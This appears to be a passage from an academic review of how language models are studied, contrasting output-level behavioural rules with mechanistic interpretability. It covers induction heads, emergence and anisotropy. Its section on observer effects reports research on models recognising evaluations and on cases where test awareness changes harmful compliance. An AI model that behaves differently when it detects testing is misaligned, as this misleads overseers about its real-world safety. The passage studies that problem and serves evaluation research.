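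A critic could answer that collecting such rules may never produce understanding, since somebody could know a thousand rules about loops, surnames and ciphers without seeing how any of them fit together. The collection could also grow very large. Holtzman and colleagues think it would take decades to catalogue the general principles in models that already exist. The rules don't seem to have been unified so far. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveys theories of large language models and finds the work scattered across isolated topics, with phenomena that are hard to bring under one framework.

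Holtzman and colleagues reply that researchers should look for the simplest set of rules rather than invent a new explanation for every task. A good behaviour would recur across tasks, as copying does. Another example comes from McCoy and colleagues, who found that models do worse when the correct answer is improbable, both when encoding and when decoding a cipher.

Mutual information offers one way to check whether rules are adding up. For two rules about loops,

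$$I(L;B_1,B_2) = I(L;B_1) + I(L;B_2 \mid B_1)$$

The last term measures how much the second rule adds for someone who already knows the first. In the earlier loop example, all further rules based on the prompt could together add at most 0.203 bits. If a tenth rule adds only 0.001 bits, it is hardly worth remembering. This check can identify redundant rules, but it can't establish that a small set of good rules exists.

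Holtzman and colleagues also question what a full explanation would look like. If every company published its models tomorrow, they argue, researchers would learn how large ChatGPT is but still couldn't explain how it writes a short story in response to almost any prompt. Nobody can explain how a person does this either. One proposed explanation is that language models stitch together long passages from their training data. Models memorise a lot of that data, but they also seem to produce text that isn't a trivial recombination of it. Holtzman and colleagues want a hypothesis that accounts for the range of a model's output and, above all, for its mistakes. By that standard, a rule that predicts when a story will lose track of a character would be progress, even without a theory of storytelling.

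### No single intended task

Fong and Vedaldi's one-line rule about robins is a good first approximation to everything their classifier does, because the classifier has only one job. According to Holtzman and colleagues, developers train most generative models without a precise purpose. The prompt "the sea at night" has no single correct output, since a poem would be as suitable as a list of hazards for sailors. An observer therefore can't assume that the model is performing a particular task, and has to choose some aspect of the output to predict.

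One might object that training gives a model a task. Language models first learn to predict the next token, and developers then train chatbots to follow instructions. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) suggest that training on language may have implicitly "programmed" these models to do many of the things that surprise people. Knowing the training task can also lead to good predictions. McCoy and colleagues used it to predict that rare ciphers would be harder for models than common ones.

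But such knowledge leaves many questions about a model's behaviour unanswered. Knowing that Qwen3-8B is meant to follow instructions doesn't let us predict which two shows it will choose from a list of 14. Designers' intentions can also be a poor guide to results. Holtzman and colleagues mention several architectures that were designed to use long contexts but often failed to do so. BERT, a language model from 2018, could often supply facts as a database would, though it wasn't trained for that purpose.

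Another of their examples suggests that generality isn't the only reason to use partial rules. Translation systems have a clear purpose, yet they often produce completely irrelevant text when the subject matter differs from that of their training data. Knowing the purpose doesn't help predict this failure, so a partial rule about when it happens would be useful for translation systems too. General models need such rules more because they have no single task.

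### The Newformer

Holtzman and colleagues begin their paper by imagining a model called the Newformer. A company releases it, and it beats all Transformers on the vast majority of benchmarks. Independent laboratories confirm the results, even on newly released benchmarks. The Newformer has no attention, the operation with which a Transformer combines information from different tokens. Some of its parts are non-differentiable, so researchers can't compute gradients through them. Training it costs so much that nobody can afford to repeat it, and smaller versions don't show the same interesting behaviours.

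Researchers could not apply tools that depend on attention to the Newformer, or retrain it with one ingredient changed. They could still run it and check whether it repeats phrases more often than its training texts do, or whether it copies its input when asked for a paraphrase. They could ask these questions immediately because people have already described the same output patterns in Transformers. Belinkov and Bisk, for example, showed that translation systems are brittle when the input contains spelling mistakes. Anyone could run the same test on the Newformer on the day of its release.

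#### From recurrent networks to Transformers

Holtzman and colleagues argue that a milder version of this has already happened. Many language models used to be LSTMs, a type of recurrent network with gates that control what the network keeps in memory. Researchers developed ways to visualise these gates, but the visualisations were no use for Transformers, which don't have them. BERT, a Transformer, replaced ELMo, an LSTM model, before anyone had a theory of what ELMo could and couldn't do.

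Internal methods tied to a particular component became obsolete with the change, but others survived. Voita and Titov trained probes on ELMo's activations, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses probes on recent Transformers. A probe needs only a list of numbers from inside the network, which every neural network can provide.

#### Architectures in 2026

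No new architecture like the imaginary Newformer has replaced the Transformer in this kind of research. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and could analyse all of them as stacks of Transformer blocks. Outsiders often can't check the architecture of commercial models because the companies don't publish it. The argument that architectures get replaced therefore still rests on one past change and an imagined one.

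An account of a model's internals can go out of date even if the architecture stays the same, because a single round of further training can noticeably change what a researcher has measured. Heidari and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones at several stages in the training of the Olmo 3 models. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between the base model and the version after the first round of fine-tuning, the similarity was 0.72 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Between the later stages it was at least 0.998.

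Rules about outputs can also fail for newer models. Holtzman and colleagues call it very unlikely that the Newformer would lack familiar behaviours such as copying. They argue that as long as people train models to imitate things that humans understand, the outputs will contain patterns that humans can see. This is a good reason to expect some patterns in any future model, but not to expect a particular rule to hold. For example, the rule that GPT-4 fails at 22 of the 25 shift ciphers did not hold for later reasoning models. Researchers can still use the test on them, because any model that accepts text can receive the same 25 ciphers.

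### Regularities of a whole system

Holtzman and colleagues compare generative models to complex systems such as the ocean. A complex system has many interacting parts whose combined behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone. Physicists know a lot about a single water molecule, including where its charges lie, but it is hard to work out from this that the sea will have waves. Yet someone who studies the sea as a whole can predict waves fairly well.

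A neural network has a similar gap between levels. A researcher can calculate exactly how any one neuron will respond to any input, but this doesn't show that the network will copy surnames into a summary. The surname rule fits in one sentence, while producing a single summary takes billions of multiplications, so the rule could be easier to find and use than an account of the interactions that produce the pattern.

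#### Two senses of emergence

Holtzman and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if it belongs to the whole system and is hard to predict from the dynamics of its components. Other researchers use the word for abilities that are absent in small models and appear in large ones. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of these sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A later study found that some such jumps become gradual improvements when success is measured on a more continuous scale. Holtzman and colleagues' definition doesn't require a jump, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

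Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter definition of emergence than surprise alone. In their view, emergence requires a shorter description of the system that still predicts what it will do. Their example is fluid dynamics, which describes a fluid by a few overall quantities, such as its mass and pressure, and can ignore the positions of individual molecules.

They also distinguish water from trained networks. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, so any complex pattern must come from their interactions. Training adjusts every part of a language model individually to fit an enormous body of text, so much of the complexity comes from the text. They argue that outputs alone can't establish emergence in such systems, and that researchers also have to find the internal structure that produces the pattern and show that it permits a simpler description.

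This objection weakens the comparison with physics. The equations of fluid dynamics form a connected theory because they use the present flow and pressure to calculate later values of both. The behaviours that researchers have found so far are more like the old rule that a falling barometer means rain. A rule about surnames, for example, can't be used to predict loops. But the objection doesn't refute any particular behaviour. The surname rule can predict summaries well whether or not copying is emergent in the stricter sense.

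Krakauer and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which a model matches every regularity in its training data separately, without forming a simpler internal model. Its output could then have as many patterns as there are regularities in human writing, and no short list of rules would cover them. Short rules can describe some complicated systems, such as the ocean, but this doesn't establish that they can describe language models.

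### Observer effects

In some ways, generative models are easier to study than the ocean or the brain. Holtzman and colleagues point out that researchers can record every step of a model's computation, rerun it exactly, and alter a copy without damaging the original. They also claim that these models have no observer effects: measuring them doesn't change the result. They contrast the models with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to perform intellectual feats but was reacting to its audience.

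Taken narrowly, the claim follows from the definition of a generative model. The function $\mathcal{M}$ takes an input and a source of randomness, not the experimenter's purpose. If a tester and an ordinary user send the same prompt, each possible output has the same probability for both.

But testers and users rarely send the same prompts. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher's data can contain "tells", details that give the model information the researcher assumes it doesn't have. Many later studies have examined tells that reveal that the prompt is a test.

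#### Whether models can recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The researchers chose questions to bring out the ability as well as possible, so these scores don't show how often a model would make the distinction unprompted.

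The results also depended on which model had written the transcripts of real use. Every model that judged these transcripts rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. In an experiment with six models, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores.

Much of the evaluation awareness in open models seems to come from prompt format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used 5,733 prompts to separate the effects of format and context. With this control, the best open model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about chance.

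Models rarely mention in their outputs that they might be in a test. Heidari and colleagues gave six models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of this. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the rate of such mentions was below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

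However, a model that rarely says it is being tested may still be able to tell. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked after the interaction (45.5% versus 12.5%), but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% versus 11.0%).

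Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 91% of answers to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, and in 8% of answers to ordinary conversations. It appeared in none of the answers to HarmBench, a test that consists of harmful requests, but in 94% of them when the system prompt announced an evaluation. This model therefore responded mainly to prompts that looked like exam questions or were called tests. Its training data included benchmarks and ordinary conversations, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

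#### Whether recognition changes the output

A model that can recognise a test might still produce the same outputs as it would otherwise. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied this in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, using pairs of harmful requests that differed only in details such as a web address. One version asked for a post for a plausible health forum, and the other for a post for a forum whose address contained "mockplatform.example".

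They then edited the weights of three open models to strengthen or weaken the signs of test awareness. In QwQ-32B, such signs appeared in the reasoning for 17.7% of these requests before the edit, 57.9% after strengthening and 0.8% after weakening. Strengthening made the models carry out more of the obviously hypothetical harmful tasks. On realistic tasks the effect varied between models, and weakening test awareness doubled the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3-32B carried out. Editing weights can have side effects, so some of these changes may not come from test awareness.

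Other evidence is also mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing signs of test awareness made the model more likely, in some cases, to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues (2026), who edited the reasoning of open models to add or remove statements about being tested and found at most small effects on the answers. Researchers therefore can't assume either way whether test cues matter for a particular output pattern.

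#### Rules established only on test prompts

Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests that look like tests and 80% of those that don't. If a share $c$ of the requests look like tests, the overall refusal rate is

$$P(\text{refusal}) = 0.98\,c + 0.80\,(1-c)$$

In a benchmark where 90% of the requests look like tests, the model refuses 96.2% of them. If only 10% of the dangerous requests from real users look like tests, the model refuses 81.8% of those. A researcher who had only the benchmark would expect the model to comply with 3.8% of dangerous requests, but it would comply with 18.2% of those from real users, a rate nearly five times as high. A larger benchmark with the same share of test-like requests would make the 3.8% estimate more precise without correcting this error.

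The rule that the model refuses about 96% of dangerous requests is still correct for the benchmark, but its stated scope should exclude ordinary use. Li and colleagues similarly recommend that developers report how recognisable a safety test is along with its results.

A researcher can also make the cue part of the rule, by predicting a refusal rate of 98% for requests that look like tests and 80% for others. Counterfactual prompts can then test the observer effect like any other behaviour. For example, the researcher could change only the web address in a request and see whether the refusal rate changes. The researcher doesn't need to assume anything about what the model recognises internally. But the method works only for cues that someone has thought of, so a researcher should also test the rule on real conversations whose users weren't trying to test the model, as CHIVE does.

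### Hosted models and open weights

Companies host most of the best-known models on their own computers. Holtzman and colleagues warn that these companies often fix unwanted output patterns without announcing it. These unannounced fixes are another source of observer effects. Suppose a researcher publishes a prompt that makes a chatbot loop, and the company then changes the model. The next researcher finds no loop and can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or the model has changed.

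Holtzman and colleagues cite examples from 2023 of models changing from day to day. They add that companies frequently withdraw models, which makes old results impossible to repeat. A rule about a hosted model should therefore state the model's version and the test date. Sending the same prompts every week would help reveal changes, though not their causes.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that this kind of research needs open models, whose weights anyone can download. A downloaded file doesn't change, so another researcher can repeat the experiment on the same model. Open weights also let researchers check what goes into and comes out of the model. A hosted service might add instructions to the prompt or filter the response, and a rule about its outputs would then describe the whole service, not just the model. A typical hosted service would not have let Abdelnabi and Salem edit a model's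 weights or let Heidari and colleagues compare stages of training.

The main difficulty is that open models may differ from the ones most people use. Holtzman and colleagues estimated that open models often lag commercial ones by only a year or two, but considered some lag inevitable because companies control most computing power and can build on anything others publish. Even a small lag could matter for rules that depend on test cues. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the four open models recognised tests with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, compared with 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that holds for an open model on a benchmark may therefore fail for a commercial one, and the only way to find out is to run the same prompts on both.

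## Does a predictive rule explain the model?

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. The same objection applies to behaviours. A rule might predict very well which prompts will make a model loop without explaining why it loops.

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as any rule that predicts a black box's responses, so by their definition a predictive rule does explain the model. A constructive empiricist could agree, because constructive empiricists hold that a theory only has to fit what people can observe. But most people who ask why a model loops want to know the cause.

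### Explanation and prediction in philosophy

Hempel and Oppenheim gave the classic defence of treating explanation and prediction alike in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They held that an explanation is an argument from particular conditions $C$ and general laws $L$ to a statement $E$ that describes the event:

$$C_1, \dots, C_m, \; L_1, \dots, L_k \;\Rightarrow\; E$$

The same argument explains an event that has already happened and predicts one that hasn't happened yet. A behaviour fits this form fairly well. The prompt supplies the conditions, the rule takes the place of a law, and the output pattern is the event.

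The barometer example suggests that we can predict an event without explaining it. Scriven argued in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959) that an explanation can also fail to predict. His example was paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, although most of them never do. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but no doctor would have predicted it. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel still argued that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, which is what a defender of behaviours needs to show.

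Both examples matter here because mutual information measures only prediction. Suppose a table in the prompt makes a model loop 1% of the time, nothing else makes it loop, and half of all prompts contain a table. The table is part of the explanation of every loop, but knowing whether a prompt contains one gives only about 0.005 bits of information about whether the model will loop. A rule that, like a barometer, predicts without explaining could easily score higher.

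*Making Things Happen* (Woodward, 2003) argues that an explanation must show how the outcome would change if somebody intervened on its cause. By this standard, a barometer reading can predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because holding the needle in place wouldn't prevent the storm.

### Prompt edits as experiments

Researchers can run this kind of test on a generative model by editing the prompt. Holtzman and Tan argue that such edits are causal interventions, like freezing or removing parts of the network, but at a different level of the system.

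For example, a model might loop on 40% of problems written in mathematical notation and 5% of those written in words. The notation could cause the looping, or it could just be more common in difficult problems. To test this, a researcher can rewrite the first group of problems in words and run them again. If the model still loops on 40% of them, the notation was not the cause. If the rate drops to 5%, something about the notation probably matters, although the rewritten problems may also be longer. The CHIVE investigation of `max` and `min` found similar evidence of a cause when renaming the two parameters nearly eliminated Gemma's error.

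A rule that passes such tests supports a causal claim about the input, but it leaves out what happens between the prompt and the response. Holtzman and Tan describe this gap using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system does and why, which representations and steps it uses, and how its physical parts carry them out. They consider prompting best suited to the first level and mechanistic interpretability to the third. Both can contribute to the second. In these terms, the rule about parameter names explains why one response contained the error and another didn't, but not which computation the names triggered.

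### One rule, different mechanisms

Two networks can follow the same rule by different methods. Holtzman and Tan mention research on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 gives 3. Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how small Transformers trained on such sums produce the answer. The networks represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, the angle for the number $a$ would be

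$$\theta_a = \frac{2\pi a}{12}$$

so 8 and 7 have angles of 240 and 210 degrees. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is the position of 3. Zhong and colleagues (2023) then found that networks can learn more than one method for these sums, and called two of them the clock and the pizza.

There are only 144 ways to add two hours on a 12-hour clock, so a researcher could check that two networks answer all of them correctly. The rule "the network adds correctly" would then predict every answer without showing which method either network uses.

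Nobody can test every input to a language model, so two models that have agreed so far may disagree on the next prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues give an example in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, one of them in the ordinary way. When they trained the other, they ignored its errors on any token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair of tokens, such as "Dursleys" in the second "the Dursleys" of a Harry Potter chapter, so it got no credit for copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, and the other model 13.3%. The method excluded 31.7% of the tokens, but the smaller amount of training signal doesn't explain the difference, because a model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random succeeded 93.5% of the time.

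Şahin and colleagues then tested in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt without changing its parameters. Each prompt contained five worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, followed by a new case. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right answer often appears among the examples and a model can succeed by copying it. A second version of the test therefore left out examples with the same answer as the new case. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

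| Tasks | Ordinary model, standard prompts | Ordinary model, answer left out | No credit for copying, standard prompts | No credit for copying, answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| 3 on whole sentences | 39.2 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.1 |
| 8 on translating words | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The rule "given five examples, the model answers about a fifth of new cases correctly" predicts both models' accuracy well on standard prompts. It overestimates the ordinary model's accuracy when the answer is left out of the examples. More than half of that model's drop in accuracy comes from the three tasks on whole sentences.

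A defender of behaviours could reply that the rule was too coarse. Even on standard prompts, the models differed significantly on 22 of the 34 tasks, so separate rules for each task would have revealed a difference without examining the models' internals. The second test was also just another set of prompts. But Şahin and colleagues had reason to try those prompts because they knew that one model had learned to copy and the other mostly hadn't. Researchers who know a mechanism can therefore use it to decide which untested inputs are worth testing.

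### From copying to induction heads

Holtzman and colleagues argue from the history of copying that researchers should look for output patterns before mechanisms. By their account, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019) discovered copying in Transformers, which led Elhage and colleagues (2021) to copying heads and then to induction heads. Both are types of attention head, a unit in a Transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

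*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, explains the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B, which a model should continue with C. It takes two kinds of head:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token's representation a record of the token before it. The representation of C now contains the information that B came just before.
2. At the second B, the induction head looks for a position with a record of B. It finds C and raises the probability that C comes next.

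This works even for random tokens that the model has never seen together, so researchers use random sequences to find induction heads. They generate $s$ random tokens, repeat them, and measure how much attention a head pays to the token that should come next:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

Here $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from position $s+i$, where token $i$ occurs for the second time, to position $i+1$, just after that token's first occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the top scores in eight small models ranged from 0.869 to 0.978, while the expected score for a random head is about 0.011.

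Olsson and colleagues (2022) noticed that induction heads form suddenly during training, just as the model becomes better at using its context. They proposed that these heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. Researchers had thus started with an observation about copying, found a mechanism behind it, and used that mechanism to explain in-context learning, a much more important output pattern. Later research has mainly revised the explanation of in-context learning.

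### The revised role of induction heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's worked examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with unshuffled answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

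Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they disabled heads of one kind by fixing their outputs at an average value, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads hurt accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also seemed to hurt accuracy, but some heads score high on both measures. When they left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

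They attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to two meanings of "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average prediction error at token $t$. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks with worked examples. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected $\Delta$ more than function-vector heads did, while the reverse held for accuracy. The two groups had explained different output patterns that shared a name. This supports Holtzman and colleagues' advice to establish what a model does before asking how, although only experiments inside the network could have shown which heads mattered for which pattern.

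Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads and change during training, never the other way round. They speculate that induction heads help the model learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin and colleagues' experiment counts against a strong version of this idea. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with one in the model trained without credit for copying. That model still developed function-vector heads, and it learned tasks that can't be solved by copying about as early in training as the ordinary model did. But it still had weakened induction heads, which may have helped.

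Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite intervention, adding short repeated sequences to the training text to encourage induction heads. Induction activity increased, but in-context learning didn't consistently improve, and the largest model did best on one set of tasks when trained on natural text alone. However, removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads did, and the relative loss was largest in the models trained only on natural text. Induction heads therefore seem to matter in ordinary models, even though increasing induction activity doesn't reliably improve in-context learning.

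How much induction heads matter also depends on how developers build the model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The first had 36 separate layers from the start. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated a block of them. The third ran one block of eight layers twice on each text. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples in all three models. But when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the second and third models lost more accuracy than the first. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the second model descended from two heads in its original four layers.

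Other parts of the network contribute too. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in three of the small models but only weakly affected it in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer, which processes each token separately, did at least as much damage. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that induction heads learn patterns in a sequence with the help of separate "context matching" heads. Disabling those heads reduced what the induction heads learned and made the model's predictions worse.

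Researchers had to revise their account of the heads behind in-context learning, but not the rule that language models tend to continue a repeated sequence. However, that rule could not have predicted any of these results about removing heads.

### Anisotropy

Holtzman and colleagues give anisotropy as an example of an internal finding that was hard to interpret without a related output pattern. If a model's embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, two chosen at random would have a cosine similarity of about 0 on average. In large language models, many embeddings point in similar directions. Several groups considered this a defect and tried to correct it. Later papers suggested that anisotropy may not limit what a model can express, may result from the Transformer architecture, and may even be useful.

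A small calculation shows why the geometry alone doesn't settle the matter. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a similarity of about 0.995, but the difference between the two vectors is the same as before. Now suppose a model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state $h$ by the token's embedding $e_i$, and somebody adds the same vector $c$ to all the embeddings:

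$$h \cdot (e_i + c) = h \cdot e_i + h \cdot c$$

Every score changes by the same amount, $h \cdot c$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they don't change, and the model generates the same text as before even though the embeddings have become extremely anisotropic.

Embeddings in real models differ in more complicated ways, so this doesn't prove that anisotropy is harmless. To find out, a researcher would need to name an output pattern that anisotropy might cause, such as confusing rare words with one another, and check whether correcting the embeddings makes that pattern less common.

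### The dispute over internal access

Holtzman and Tan go further and argue that researchers undervalue prompting in general. They credit it with revealing in-context learning and step-by-step reasoning, and say interpretability has "largely confirmed hypotheses we've already formulated". Prompting also works on models of any size, whereas reverse engineering billions of parameters may be impossible, and it lets researchers test an idea before they can define it precisely. For example, they can ask a model to think step by step, which draws on many associations in its training data, without specifying where in the network those associations are.

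Mechanistic researchers have emphasised rigour. Holtzman and Tan quote a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, which proposes studying a neural network much as biologists study an organism, by making claims that evidence could refute. Holtzman and Tan reply that claims about prompts can meet the same standard, and that a model's output probabilities are as objective as its weights. This seems right, but it doesn't show that studying prompts and studying a network's internals can be used to answer the same questions. Holtzman and Tan themselves regard the methods as complementary, like psychology and neuroscience.

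The case for internal access is stronger when someone has to find failures that nobody has seen yet. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read responses will miss problems. With access to the weights, they can compute which changes to a prompt would make a harmful response more likely. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model to check for dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show. The paper also recommends giving auditors information from outside the model, such as documentation of its training.

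CHIVE found that tools for reading activations didn't improve predictions, but those predictions were about edits that somebody had already proposed. An auditor first has to find a prompt that causes trouble, so the finding doesn't refute this argument. What the auditor finds can still be a behaviour. If an auditor uses the weights to find a phrase that reliably makes a model give forbidden instructions, anyone can then test the phrase without access to the weights. Internal access can therefore help auditors find behaviours that ordinary prompting would probably miss.

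### How much circuit tracing covers

The objection that behaviours are partial applies to mechanistic accounts too. As Holtzman and Tan point out, the entire computation behind a response would be useless as an explanation, so any readable account of a large model's mechanism has to leave most of it out.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies Anthropic's circuit-tracing method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The researchers train a substitute for part of the network, built from components that are easier to label. For a single prompt, they then graph how the active components affect one another and the next token. They check the graph by suppressing or boosting components in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

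The researchers report that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They believe they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, even in the successful cases. The method also takes the attention patterns as given. It can trace the information an induction head passes on, but it can't explain why the head attended to one token rather than another.

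The figure of a quarter is hard to compare with the scores of behaviours because it is the share of prompts for which the researchers were satisfied with the result. They also chose the prompts themselves, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the method would work on ordinary conversations. Each graph covers only one prompt, so further tests are needed to show whether the same circuit operates on other prompts.

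Complete accounts seem possible for small networks with a narrow task, such as those trained on modular addition. For large language models, both kinds of explanation are partial, and they support different predictions. An account of induction heads predicts what happens if somebody disables a head, while the rule about `max` and `min` predicts what happens if a user renames a parameter, whichever circuit is responsible.
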